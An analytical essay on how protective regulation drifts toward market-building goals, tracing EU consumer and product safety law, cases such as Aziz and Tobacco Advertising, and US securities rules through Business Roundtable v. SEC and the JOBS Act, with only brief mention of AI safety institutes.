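# How protective regulation comes to serve market building, and whether AI safety policy is following the same course

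## What does it mean for a protective rule to become a means of building markets?

Governments make many rules to protect people from harm they could not easily avoid by themselves. A shopper cannot take an electric heater apart to see whether it will catch fire, so the law requires the manufacturer to test it before sale. Lawmakers can defend that test by arguing that bad heaters burn houses down. They can also argue that people who trust the test will buy more heaters, including from unfamiliar makers and from shops in other countries, so trade will grow. The laboratory and the pass mark are the same in both cases, and for most heaters it does not matter which argument the lawmakers had in mind.

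European lawmakers have moved from justifying product safety rules as protection towards justifying them as a way to improve the market. The EU's 2001 directive on general product safety had a single stated purpose, which was to ensure that products on sale are safe. A new law replaced it in 2023. In Article 1 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the stated objective is "to improve the functioning of the internal market" "while providing for a high ...", which makes safety a condition on another purpose. (The internal market is the EU's single market, in which goods, services, people and capital move freely.) It is harder to tell whether people who buy the products are worse off as a result. The same question arises in financial regulation and chemicals law, and lately over the bodies that governments have set up to deal with the risks of artificial intelligence.

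### Two kinds of goal

A protective goal is the aim of preventing or repairing harm to people who cannot guard against it themselves. A market-enabling goal is the aim of creating, widening or speeding up a market, including through innovation, adoption, competitiveness and growth. Goal drift is a lasting shift of weight from a protective goal to a market-enabling one, however it happens.

"Weight" is the important word in that definition, because a protective law can have market aims from the start. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 lists protection against unreasonable risks of injury as its first purpose. Its third is to develop uniform safety standards and reduce conflicts among state and local rules, which helps manufacturers that sell nationwide at least as much as it helps people at risk of injury. So a market goal in the text of a protective law doesn't by itself show drift,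 which requires a change in how the law's goals are ranked.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf made a related distinction between market-making policies, which open or create markets, and market-correcting policies, which limit or repair what markets do. A treaty that abolishes tariffs is a clear example of market-making. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni's *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU* lists social welfare provision and labour rights among market-correcting policies. Scharpf argued in *Negative and Positive Integration in the Political Economy of European Welfare States* (1995) that within a nation state the two kinds are equally legitimate in principle and have to win political support on the same terms, but he thought that the EU's institutions favour market-making.

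Product safety fits this distinction badly. Scharpf (2001), in *What Have We Learned?*, separated policies that merely remove obstacles to trade from "market-enabling" ones, which harmonize national product standards and turnover taxes. His term is narrower than market building as defined above, which includes growth and innovation generally. A manufacturer who faces a different standard in each country cannot sell the same heater in all of them. Some common standards only make equipment compatible, but others exist to protect consumers, workers or the environment, and these also give producers one large market. Reading a rule is therefore not enough to classify it as either protective or market-building.

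### How an institution changes while it stays in place

Political scientists long looked for institutional change mainly in crises and sudden breaks. *Beyond Continuity* (Streeck and Thelen, 2005) collected cases of slower change that was "incremental but cumulatively transformative". *Explaining Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen) opens with the example of the British House of Lords. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it and had several chances to do so in the twentieth century. Instead, governments of different parties cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and later removed most of the hereditary members. Over that time, what had been an assembly of aristocrats became a defender of civil liberties.

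Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four routes, and one invented country can illustrate all of them. After a winter of house fires, its parliament passed a Heater Safety Act and founded a Heater Safety Office.

Displacement means that new rules replace old ones. For example, Parliament repeals the Heater Safety Act and passes a Heater Trade Act, under which the laboratories mostly check that heaters will work with the sockets of neighbouring countries. This can happen overnight, or slowly if the new rules at first compete with the old ones and manufacturers switch one at a time.

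With layering, lawmakers leave the old rules in place and add new ones. The Heater Safety Act stays the same except for one new section, which requires the Office to also help heater makers export. Each addition may be small, but Mahoney and Thelen argue that additions can accumulate until they change the logic of the whole.

Conversion gives a rule a new purpose without changing its text. Suppose the act has always told the Office to "promote safe heaters", but a new director takes this to mean promoting heater sales and sends half the inspectors to trade fairs. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give a real case from American law. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade", but corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was also a restraint of trade.

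The last route is policy drift. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) use the term only for cases in which the same rules come to have different effects because the world has changed, while neither the formal rules nor their interpretation has. Suppose that the Heater Safety Act requires the Office to fire-test gas heaters and to issue export certificates for heaters of every kind. People switch to battery heaters, nobody amends the act, and ten years later the staff do almost nothing but issue certificates. The US minimum wage is the textbook example, since it buys less each year that prices rise and Congress does not act. Galvin and Hacker also mention agencies whose inspectors fail to keep pace with the growth of what they inspect. Scholars differ a little on how much intention the term implies. Hacker and his co-authors wrote in 2015 of rules that people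 deliberately hold in place, while Galvin and Hacker allow that lawmakers may lack the votes or be busy with something else.

In Mahoney and Thelen's account, how rules change depends on how easily their defenders can block a change and how much room the rules leave for interpretation. When defenders are weak, opponents can replace tight rules or convert loose ones to new purposes. When defenders are strong, opponents are more likely to succeed by adding to tight rules or neglecting loose ones. Protective rules usually have defenders, because few politicians want to vote against safety. This suggests that additions and neglect should be more common than repeal.

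Each of the four routes can lead in more than one direction. Mahoney and Thelen describe how Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 and made it weak more or less on purpose. Officials and civil rights groups then brought cases, courts read the law broadly, and the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. In two of Galvin and Hacker's four American cases, welfare and disability insurance, policy drift expanded a programme. "Policy drift" therefore names a route and "goal drift" a direction, and one can occur without the other. If the Heater Safety Office had never issued export certificates, the switch to battery heaters would have left it with less to do but would not have advanced any market goal. That decay would still be bad, but it would not be goal drift.

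The term "goal drift" has to cover all four routes because the people a rule protects have no reason to care which route the change took. It also has to cover them because an observer who watches only parliament will notice displacement and layering but miss conversion and policy drift, which leave the statutes unchanged.

### What goal drift is not

Goal drift is easiest to distinguish from open deregulation. In open deregulation, parliament abolishes the Heater Safety Office, says why, and lets anyone sell any heater. Voters can see what has happened and punish the politicians responsible if they like. Under goal drift, the Office survives. It may even grow, and manufacturers may face more rules than before, because building a market often takes a good deal of regulation. The distinction is less clear when parliament replaces a protective act with one that offers little protection. This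 is goal drift if officials continue to make and apply rules in the field for a new purpose, and deregulation if they don't.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public, is one possible cause of goal drift, but either can occur without the other. A minister who has never met a heater maker may sincerely think that the public needs growth more than it needs a slightly lower risk of fire, and may win an election on that view. A captured regulator can keep protection as its official goal while approving every heater that its favored manufacturers submit.

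A change of government is harder to rule out as an explanation. New ministers bring new priorities, and their successors may bring the old ones back, which is why the definition says "lasting." If the new ranking survives the next change of government, or if governments of opposed parties push it in the same direction, the electoral cycle alone does not explain it. A young institution may not have existed long enough for this test.

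### Six signs

Outside observers can't see a regime's goals directly, so they have to infer a shift in goals from other indicators. In most regimes, they can observe six.

1. The stated purpose, in a statute, a mission statement or a founding speech. The order of the aims matters, and so do small linking words like "while" and "subject to".

2. The legal basis (the treaty or constitutional power on which a law rests, which limits what the law may say it is for) or the ministry in charge. An office that moves from the health ministry to the trade ministry gets a new minister to please, even if its staff keep the same desks.

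3. Who must prove what when evidence is lacking. If the manufacturer has to show that a heater is safe, doubt keeps it off the shelf. If the Office has to show that it is dangerous, doubt leaves it there. With a new technology, where nobody has much evidence, this one rule can settle most outcomes.

4. Whom the officials treat as their client. It may be the person who could be burned, or it may be the firm that is waiting for a certificate. There is also a halfway case that is easy to miss, in which officials still talk about consumers but mean people whose confidence to buy needs a lift.

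5. What counts as success, and where money and enforcement go. An annual report can lead with fires prevented or with the average number of days to approval. Budgets are more telling than either, since they show how many inspectors are left to find anything.

6. How officials decide conflict cases. A conflict case is a decision in which the protective and the market-enabling goal demand different things, so that the outcome shows which one ranks first. An example would be a heater that caught fire in three homes out of a million, whose maker is the country's largest exporter.

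These signs can point in different directions, as they do for the EU's product safety law. On the first sign, the law moved towards the market, and Article 1 read alone suggests that protection lost ground. The second also points towards the market, because the law rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the power to legislate for the internal market. But the third, the duties the law imposes, points towards protection. According to the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, manufacturers must draw up technical documentation with the information needed "to prove that those products are safe". The European Parliament's *General Product Safety Regulation*, an official summary, describes the law as strengthening the duties of manufacturers, importers and distributors, and as requiring particular attention to risks for children, older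 people and people with disabilities.

A new name or preamble is weak evidence that a rule's purpose has changed, mainly because drafters choose such wording for many reasons. If they rely on an internal market power, they have to present the law as serving the internal market, whatever they cared about most. A minister may rename an office to please a newspaper or a foreign ally. But the new wording may still help to cause a change later. Mahoney and Thelen stress that no rule is precise enough to cover every situation, so somebody will always have to interpret it, and that person can cite a purpose clause that puts the market first.

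Conflict cases are better evidence because somebody loses something whichever way the regulator decides. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a regulator who puts protection first still decides one conflict case in five for the market, since the danger sometimes turns out to be slight, and that a regulator whose goals have drifted does so in four cases out of five. A single decision for the market is then four times as likely under drift, so it multiplies the odds of drift by four, which is only suggestive. Five such decisions in a row multiply the odds by 1,024, while three for the market and two for protection multiply them by only four. A new preamble might multiply the odds by 1.2, if drafters would write it almost as readily without drift.

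The real figures will be less extreme, because decisions by the same director under the same minister are not independent, and five of them provide less information than the multiplication implies. Outsiders also see only the conflicts that come to a decision. An office that has stopped looking for dangerous heaters will have no conflict cases, so its record will look spotless. The fifth sign therefore has to be read together with the sixth, because a run of conflict cases is strong evidence only if somebody was paid to find them.

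In consumer law or finance, observers usually have to reconstruct this shift decades later. Governments founded the first AI safety institutes only in 2023. These public bodies test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to block a release. Because they are so new, observers can still compare what officials promised with what they do while the people involved are around to answer for it. But the institutes have had little time to accumulate cases in which protection and market building conflict.

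## How did European consumer protection law become law for the internal market?

In March 1962 President John F. Kennedy told the US Congress that consumers were the only important economic group without effective organisation, and he listed four rights they should have: to safety, to information, to choice and to a hearing. European governments were taking up the same problem. More people were buying on credit, from door-to-door salesmen, or under standard terms that the seller had written and buyers could not negotiate. Bartl's *Reimagining Consumption* (2024), a study of EU consumer policy since 1975, describes how differently countries responded. In France, trade unions took up the consumer's cause in the 1960s, and the state concentrated on prices, health and safety. Britain passed a Fair Trading Act in 1973 and a Consumer Credit Act in 1974. West Germany followed with a law on standard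 contract terms in 1976. The lawmakers behind these acts saw the typical buyer as weaker than the seller and in need of the state's help.

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted its first consumer programme in 1975. In *The Necessity of a New Concept for the Further Development*, the German legal scholar Hans-W. Micklitz traces the programme to Kennedy's message. It listed five rights, dropping Kennedy's right to choice and adding redress and the protection of economic interests. Its drafters believed that the balance had shifted towards suppliers and that the buyer had become "merely a unit in a mass market". They wanted to protect buyers from one-sided contracts, harsh credit terms and high-pressure selling. Bartl reads the programme as a document about conflict, in which consumers had to organise and governments had to side with the weaker party.

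The programme was not law, and the Community's founding treaty of 1957 gave it no power to legislate for consumers. The treaty did allow the governments, if they all agreed, to harmonise national laws that directly affected the common market. Lawmakers used that power for the Doorstep Selling Directive of 1985. A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own law. This one gave people at least seven days to cancel a contract they had made with a salesman at home. Its preamble gives a protective reason, that such salesmen catch people unprepared, and a market reason, that differences between national rules may affect the common market. Only the market reason gave the Community the power to act. Relying on it did little harm at the time, since the directive let countries protect buyers more strongly.

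The Single European Act of 1986 let a qualified majority of governments pass laws for the internal market, so a single government could no longer block them. It also told the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to start from a high level of protection in its consumer proposals. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 gave consumer protection its own article, with two routes to legislation. Lawmakers could use the internal market power as before, or they could take specific action to support member states' existing policies. Only the second route guaranteed that countries could keep stricter rules. Lawmakers have rarely used the second route (a 1998 directive on price labels is one example), and nearly all the important consumer directives are based on the internal market power.

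### A trade reason for every rule

The EU's power to legislate for the internal market has limits, which the Court of Justice set out in 2000 in the Tobacco Advertising case (C-376/98). Two years earlier, EU lawmakers had adopted a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty did not let them harmonise national laws to protect public health, so they relied on their internal market power. This made some sense for magazines, because a magazine printed in a country that allows cigarette advertisements may be unlawful to sell in a neighbouring country that bans them, and a common rule removes that obstacle. But the directive also covered posters, cinema advertisements, and the parasols and ashtrays that tobacco firms gave to cafés. Germany, which other governments had outvoted, asked the Court to annul it.

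The Court did so, holding that the treaty contained no general power to regulate the internal market and that differences between national laws were not enough on their own to justify a common one. A law on this legal basis must genuinely improve the conditions for trade by removing obstacles or appreciable distortions of competition. Banning advertisements on ashtrays, for example, did not make ashtrays easier to trade. In 2003 lawmakers passed a narrower ban covering the press, radio, the internet and the sponsorship of cross-border events, and the Court upheld it in 2006.

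The legal basis therefore affected the substance of the law as well as its preamble. Advertising on a café parasol may well tempt a smoker more than a magazine advertisement does, but the EU could not ban it because the parasol stays in the café. It is less clear how much protection was lost, since member states could still ban such advertising themselves. The Court also accepted that once a law meets the trade condition, concern for health may be a decisive factor in what lawmakers choose. They can therefore pass a strongly protective law on a market basis if they can also give a trade reason for it. The 2023 product safety law rests on this power, as does most of the EU's AI Act.

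### The average consumer

To decide whether a label is misleading, a court has to assume some kind of reader. German courts traditionally assumed a hasty and uncritical one, and they could ban an advertisement if it misled as few as ten or fifteen per cent of its audience. This protected careless shoppers but made trade harder, because a manufacturer who wanted to sell the same packet in every country had to satisfy the courts that assumed the most gullible customer.

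The Court of Justice faced the problem in a series of cases about imports. A 1995 case concerned Mars ice cream bars imported from France with "+10%" printed on a coloured band. The band covered more than a tenth of the wrapper, and a German association objected that buyers would think the bar had grown by as much as the band's share of the wrapper. The Court answered that reasonably circumspect consumers know that the size of such a marking need not match the size of the increase.

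Three years later the Court of Justice fully defined this consumer in Gut Springenheide (C-210/96). A German firm was selling "six-grain" eggs, although the six cereals made up only 60 per cent of the hens' feed. The German court asked whether the expectations that counted were those of an informed average consumer or a casual one. The Court of Justice told it to consider an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A judge could usually decide what such a consumer would think without ordering a survey.

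In 2005 EU lawmakers made the average consumer the benchmark of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which governs advertising and sales to consumers in general. They kept a separate test for groups that are vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity, but it applies only if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. Hondius (2006), in *The Notion of Consumer*, objected that the Court's approach increasingly left out consumers who are really weak, illiterate or poor. An average-consumer test seems bound to do this, because the people most likely to be misled by a label are mostly less careful than average. The Court's approach has some merit, though, because banning every claim that might confuse the least attentive tenth of shoppers would deprive the rest of information they could have used.

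Micklitz built a broader argument on this change of person. In *The Expulsion of the Concept of Protection from the Consumer Law* (2012), subtitled "a bittersweet polemic", he argued that consumer protection law had become consumer law without the protection. National laws had been designed around a weak consumer whom business could exploit. To complete the internal market, the EU needed consumers who compare offers, read the information and order from abroad when the price is good. People who can't do these things contribute little to integration, so a law designed for integration has little reason to be written around them.

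He thought a new aim had replaced protection, and in later work he called it "access justice". Under it, the law tries to give everybody a fair chance to take part in the market, while the older national laws had tried to shift some power or money to the weaker side. He also saw social protection returning through general civil law. On the definitions used here, the move to the average consumer is goal drift if the old standard protected weak people and the new one lasts. The new standard has lasted for almost thirty years. It is more doubtful that the old one protected weak people in the case of a "+10%" ice cream bar than in the case of a loan to somebody who cannot read the contract.

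### Full harmonisation

When a law's purpose is trade rather than protection, a country that protects its shoppers more than its neighbours do becomes a problem, because foreign sellers then have one more difference to deal with. The early directives mostly set minimum standards that member states could exceed (minimum harmonisation). From about 2000 the Commission pressed for full harmonisation, under which states may not go further than the EU rule. Howells (2006), in *The Rise of European Consumer Law*, accepted that full harmonisation is sometimes right but suspected that the EU was choosing it too quickly.

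The 2005 directive on unfair practices was a large step in this direction. It lists 31 practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that a product can cure illness. Judges must assess any other practice case by case, and member states may not add their own bans in the field the directive covers.

A 2009 case showed what this meant for Belgium, which prohibited most combined offers, in which a customer gets one product by buying another. The oil company Total was offering drivers three weeks of free breakdown assistance when they bought at least 25 litres of fuel, and a rival provider of breakdown assistance sued. The Court held that Belgium could not keep a general ban, since combined offers were not among the 31. A Belgian judge could still stop a particular offer that misled or pressured people, but only if somebody brought a case and proved it. The burden of proof had therefore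 moved from the trader to whoever objects, which is the third sign in the previous section. It is less clear that the public lost much, since drivers got free assistance and the plaintiff was a competitor.

In October 2008 the Commission proposed to go much further by merging four directives, on doorstep selling, distance selling, unfair contract terms and the sale of goods, into one fully harmonised law. At that time, a British buyer who acted quickly could reject a faulty washing machine and get the money back. Under the proposal, the seller could have insisted on repairing or replacing it first. Countries with longer lists of banned contract terms would have had to replace them with the EU's list. Governments and members of the European Parliament resisted, and the resulting Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 left out nearly everything on unfair terms and faulty goods. According to Bartl,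 this was one of three harmonisation projects that the Commission failed to complete in those years, largely because some member states did not want to hand over so much power.

The remaining parts of the proposal were still fully harmonised, including the right to cancel an online purchase. Before the new rules applied in 2014, if a web shop failed to tell customers about this right, German customers could cancel at any time, while British customers had three months and seven working days. Afterwards both had twelve months and fourteen days. For customers whom the shop did inform, the British period rose from seven working days to fourteen calendar days, and the German period stayed at fourteen days. The new rules therefore lengthened the British period in both cases and shortened the German one only where the seller had failed to inform the customer.

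| | Germany before | Britain before | Both from 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop informs the customer | 14 days | 7 working days | 14 days |
| Shop fails to do so | No limit | 3 months and 7 working days | 12 months and 14 days |

The larger drawback of full harmonisation is probably that it slows governments' response to new sales tricks, which a comparison of old and new rules doesn't show. Under minimum harmonisation, a government that sees a new trick can ban it the next year. Under full harmonisation, it has to wait for the Commission to propose a change and for a majority of other governments to agree, unless the directive's general clauses already cover the trick. The drawback therefore grows with the speed at which sellers invent new tricks. But full harmonisation also prevents a minister from weakening protection alone.

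Lawmakers have sometimes made exceptions to full harmonisation. When they fully harmonised the rules on faulty goods in 2019, they let countries keep longer guarantee periods and a right to reject goods within the first thirty days. These exceptions could have settled the 2008 dispute, and lawmakers may have written them with it in mind.

### The confident consumer

The Commission often defended its programme of harmonisation by appealing to a "confident consumer", who would happily buy across borders, and so strengthen the internal market, if the law made it feel safe. Wilhelmsson (2004), in *The Abuse of the "Confident Consumer"*, pointed out that this argument had come to serve two purposes. People first used it to justify a minimum of protection throughout the Community, on the reasoning that a shopper from Lille will order from Athens if she knows that Greek law will protect her adequately.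 Others then used it to justify identical rules everywhere, on the theory that she will order only if Greek law is the same as French law.

Wilhelmsson attacked both versions, and the second looks much weaker than the first. It holds only if the shopper knows her rights in France, suspects that they differ in Greece, and stays at home for that reason. Few people know their rights that well even in their own country. If she is nervous, it is more likely because the parcel has to travel 2,000 kilometres, because she can't complain in Greek, or because she doubts that she will get a refund. Aligning the length of the guarantee removes none of these worries. Twigg-Flesner, in *The Importance of Law and Harmonisation for the EU's Confident Consumer*, likewise argues that the EU overrates what law, and harmonised law in particular, does for confidence.

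The case for identical rules is stronger from the seller's side. A small shop in Ghent that wants to sell in every member state has to find out what each country requires, and a single set of rules would save it money. Whether the saving is worth the lost protection depends on the rule. But consumer ministers might have accepted identical rules less readily if the Commission had justified them by business costs. The word "abuse" in Wilhelmsson's title is strong but not unfair, since the consumer confidence argument let policymakers present a limit on protection as a service to the people who were losing it.

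Bartl traces this way of thinking through the Commission's policy papers from 1975 to 2020, treating each as evidence of an "imaginary", meaning a shared picture of how the economy works and what government, law and consumers are for. In the 1981 programme the Commission still spoke of rights but warned that too much regulation could "over-institutionalize" relations between buyers and sellers. In 1985 it criticised governments that treated consumer policy as something only for good times, and argued that consumer confidence in the safety and quality of products raises sales. The 1990 plan omitted the consumer rights that had appeared in the earlier programmes and was organised around building confidence in the internal market.

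In Bartl's reading, consumer protection law had fully become law for the internal market by 1998. The Commission asked consumers for "a new maturity" and expected that reconciling their interests with those of business would usually be "a positive-sum game". Protection was now mainly for people with special weaknesses. In 2001 the aim was as much protection as possible at minimal cost to business. After the financial crisis, the Commission noted in its 2012 agenda that consumer spending made up 56 per cent of the EU's GDP and could help to lead Europe out of the slump. On this view, consumer law supports the economy by helping people to shop.

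Bartl provides the fullest evidence that the law's stated purpose changed, because she compares the same kind of document by the same body over 45 years, long enough to show that the change outlived many governments and Commissions. Her comparison is weaker evidence of what the law did. The Commission writes such papers to persuade governments and the Parliament, so it has to use whatever terms are popular with them, and Bartl deliberately leaves out the Court of Justice. Her own account also includes an awkward case, the law on unfair contract terms. It grew out of the 1985 paper, which tied consumer policy to the market, yet it gave courts the power to strike down terms that sellers had written. The Commission justified the law by the difficulty of reading contracts in foreign languages, but lawmakers did not limit it to cross-border contracts, and people have mostly used it within their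 own countries.

### Mortgages and unfair terms

Mohamed Aziz was one of those people. In 2007 he borrowed €138,000 from a Catalan savings bank, with his family's home as security. The contract let the bank call in the whole loan after a single missed payment and charge 18.75 per cent interest on arrears. He stopped paying in 2008, nobody bid for the home at auction, and the bank took it over at half its assessed value. The family was evicted in January 2011. Under Spanish law, the court that handled the repossession could not consider whether the contract was unfair. Aziz could raise this in a separate lawsuit, but the judge there could not halt the eviction and could only award him compensation afterwards.

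In 2013 the Court of Justice held in Aziz (C-415/11) that the Unfair Contract Terms Directive did not allow Spanish rules under which a family could lose its home before any judge had checked its mortgage for unfair terms, since the right against such terms would then give little protection. The Spanish parliament changed the law two months later. In 2016 the Court went further in a dispute about "floor clauses", which had kept Spanish borrowers from benefiting when interest rates fell. The Spanish Supreme Court had found these clauses void if banks had not explained them properly, but it limited refunds to money paid after its own 2013 judgment, partly out of concern for the economic consequences. The Court of Justice rejected that limit, so the banks had to repay everything they had collected under the void clauses.

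These are clear conflict cases. The banks stood to lose a lot of money and Spain was in or just out of a housing and banking crisis, yet the Court decided for the borrowers both times. It did so under a directive that is based on the internal market power and mentions trade in its preamble. The rulings therefore count against the view that a market basis strips a law of its protective content. They also weaken the claim that the EU takes protection away from people in countries with generous laws, since Spanish law had left Aziz without help.

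*The Double-Headed Approach of the ECJ Concerning Consumer Protection* (Unberath and Johnston 2007) gives the most convincing explanation of why the same Court imagined such a careful buyer of eggs and ice cream. When a national protective rule restricts imports, the Court examines it strictly and assumes that consumers can look after themselves. When it interprets a protective directive, it reads the text generously, and in the cases on unfair terms it starts from a consumer who has less knowledge and bargaining power than the seller. The Court's view of the consumer therefore depends a good deal on the kind of case. This also limits what Aziz can show about lawmaking, because judges can read a directive generously only after lawmakers have passed it. Bartl's description of the Court as a corrector of EU legislation that sometimes neglected the parties to the contract also depends on there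 being legislation to correct.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The most recent evidence is the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national legislation. It would keep the old rules and add new ones on manipulative website design ("dark patterns"), influencer marketing, addictive features, subscriptions, and purchases inside games. In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law, called it the biggest reform of consumer law in twenty years.

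The stated reasons combine consumer protection with market building, but protection comes first. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) aims to reduce harm to consumers from problematic digital practices, improve traders' compliance, and give businesses more harmonised rules for cross-border sales. The memorandum mentions risks to mental and physical wellbeing as well as to people's finances. The surrounding politics leaned more towards the market. In November 2025 the Commission had adopted a consumer agenda for the next five years. The Council of the EU's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* record that the agenda's subtitle includes "consumer protection, competitiveness and sustainable growth" and that its first priority is to complete the single market. Armangau's *EU Digital Fairness Act is for business as much as consumers* (2025) reports that the responsible commissioner,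 Michael McGrath, told retailers the coming law would ease burdens on business too.

Business groups still objected. In a joint letter of March 2026, published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026), they complained that the plans contradicted the EU's political commitments to simplification and competitiveness. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC put the harm from unfair online practices at €7.9 billion or more a year and asked for stronger rules. The Commission published the proposal despite the business groups' objections, at a time when competitiveness was one of its main slogans. This is hard to reconcile with the view that market goals always prevail.

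The proposal would tighten full harmonisation by replacing 27 national versions with one text. But this uniformity would help enforcement, because the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Under the proposal, it reports, the Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine firms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Commission could also add new dark patterns to the list of banned practices without a new law, which would shorten the wait that full harmonisation imposes. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power and would extend it to the whole list, including offline practices.

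The proposal would also recognise that a misfortune or other grave circumstance can make a consumer vulnerable, whereas the 2005 directive named only infirmity, age and credulity. Sibony and colleagues count this as an advance, because vulnerability would no longer depend only on belonging to a category. A recently widowed man of forty with a good education might qualify. The exception for vulnerable consumers would cover more people, but the law would still not treat the weak consumer of 1975 as the normal case.

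The proposal also has gaps. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising does not include one. The ban on targeting minors applies only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, and traders need not collect more data to find out. A smaller gap concerns trial subscriptions. A free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer expressly confirms it at the end, but Busch points out that this rule would not cover a trial that costs one euro. The Parliament and the governments have yet to take positions, so any of these provisions may become stricter or weaker.

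## How did financial regulators acquire duties to promote growth and competitiveness?

EU lawmakers gave consumer law a market purpose partly because the treaties offered them few other powers. American and British lawmakers were free to give financial regulators purely protective duties, so when they added growth or competitiveness, they did so by choice. Britain's regulator had a competitiveness clause from 2001. Parliament dropped it after the 2008 financial crisis and brought back a stronger one in 2023, so researchers can compare British regulation with and without such a duty.

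### Protection and confidence in American securities law

In 1933 a US House committee estimated that Americans had bought $50 billion of new securities in the decade after the First World War, and that half had proved worthless. President Franklin D. Roosevelt asked Congress for a law that would put "the burden of telling the whole truth on the seller". The resulting Securities Act of 1933 requires companies to disclose their finances and register their shares before offering them to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended disclosure to companies whose shares were already trading on exchanges and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws.

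The main purpose of the Securities Act of 1933 was to protect investors, but Roosevelt also told Congress that the law should "bring back public confidence". Restoring confidence was partly a market goal, since companies could hardly raise money from people who no longer trusted them. Lawmakers did not need to rank the two goals, because both called for honest disclosure.

Congress added explicit market goals to the SEC's duties in the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. When the SEC decides whether a new rule is in the public interest, it must now consider, "in addition to the protection of investors", whether the rule "will promote efficiency, competition, and capital formation". Capital formation means companies raising money to invest. This is layering, because the duty to protect investors stayed in place. The act also came close to full harmonisation. Some states had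 barred companies from selling shares to residents on terms that state officials thought unfair. Congress took away that power for nationally traded securities, though states could still prosecute fraud.

### Business Roundtable v. SEC

Shareholders of an American company elect its directors, but they usually have no real choice, because the existing board nominates one candidate for each seat. The company pays to send all shareholders a voting card with these names. Anyone who prefers a different candidate has to print and mail separate cards and pay for a campaign.

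In August 2010 the SEC voted three to two to adopt a "proxy access" rule, which would have let shareholders who had held at least 3 per cent of the votes for three years put their own candidates on the company's proxy card, for up to a quarter of the board seats. Congress had expressly authorised such a rule a month earlier in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. Two business associations, the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce, sued before the rule took effect, and in July 2011 a federal appeals court struck it down.

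In *Bus. Roundtable v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n*, Ginsburg (2011) wrote for the court that the SEC had a "unique obligation" to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation. If the SEC failed to inform itself and the public about a rule's economic consequences, the rule was arbitrary and therefore unlawful. The court rejected most of the SEC's analysis.

The SEC had suggested that costs might be limited because directors might decide not to fight a rival candidate. Ginsburg called this speculation, since the SEC had no evidence that directors ever do so. The Chamber had submitted figures from recent contests, which had cost larger companies $4 million to $14 million and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million. The SEC neither made its own estimate nor explained why it couldn't. It had also dismissed some costs, such as distracted managers, because it said they came from shareholders' existing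 right under state law to nominate directors. The court replied that the SEC had to consider how much the new rule would add to those costs.

The SEC had relied on two studies to argue that dissident directors improve companies. The court found both unpersuasive, and opponents had submitted many studies suggesting the opposite. In one, companies where dissidents won seats did 19 to 40 per cent worse than their peers over the next two years. The SEC had also failed to deal properly with the concern that union and state pension funds would threaten to nominate directors in order to win concessions for workers. And it was inconsistent about how often shareholders would use the rule, citing predictions of frequent use when it estimated their savings on printing and postage but assuming rare use when it estimated companies' costs.

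That last criticism is hard to answer. But the court found only that the SEC had not shown enough in more than seventy-five pages of analysis, not that the rule would damage efficiency or capital formation. The 1996 act requires the SEC to "consider" these goals, not to prove that a rule has a net benefit. Nobody could know how often shareholders would use a right they had never had, or how their directors would perform, so whoever had to supply the evidence was likely to lose, and the court required it from the SEC. Because Congress had placed these goals beside protection in 1996 (layering), the court could turn them into a burden of proof on protective rules in 2011 (conversion), although the wording of the statute had not changed.

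The case is weaker evidence about people who cannot protect themselves. A 3 per cent stake in a company worth $10 billion is $300 million, so the rule's direct users would have been pension funds and asset managers. The Congressional Research Service's *Proxy Access Reform* records that opponents also claimed to speak for small investors, objecting that the rule would strengthen large investors, such as unions, at the expense of small ones. Most of the largest American companies later adopted similar rights, often under pressure from pension funds, but shareholders have hardly ever used those rights.

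The ruling probably mattered more for rules that the SEC had yet to write. *The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable* predicted that agencies would have to hire more and better economists, that rulemaking would cost more, and that fewer kinds of rule would survive. In 2023 another appeals court struck down an SEC rule on share buybacks, partly because the SEC had not done enough to quantify its effects. But in 2014 the court that decided Business Roundtable had accepted the SEC's economic analysis of a disclosure rule about conflict minerals from Congo, even though the SEC could not quantify the benefits. The duty also applies when the SEC loosens a rule, so investors could in principle use it to challenge deregulation.

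### From the JOBS Act to the SEC of 2026

In 2012 Congress went further and exempted many companies from existing investor protections. The stated purpose of the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act was to increase "American job creation and economic growth" by making it easier for young companies to raise money on public markets. A company with annual revenue below $1 billion could sell shares to the public with two years of audited accounts instead of three. It could also go up to five years without the outside audit of internal controls that Congress had required after the Enron fraud. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, warned senators that the definition of an eligible company was so broad that investors would lose important protections even in very large companies. Congress passed the act with large majorities from both parties, and President Barack Obama signed it.

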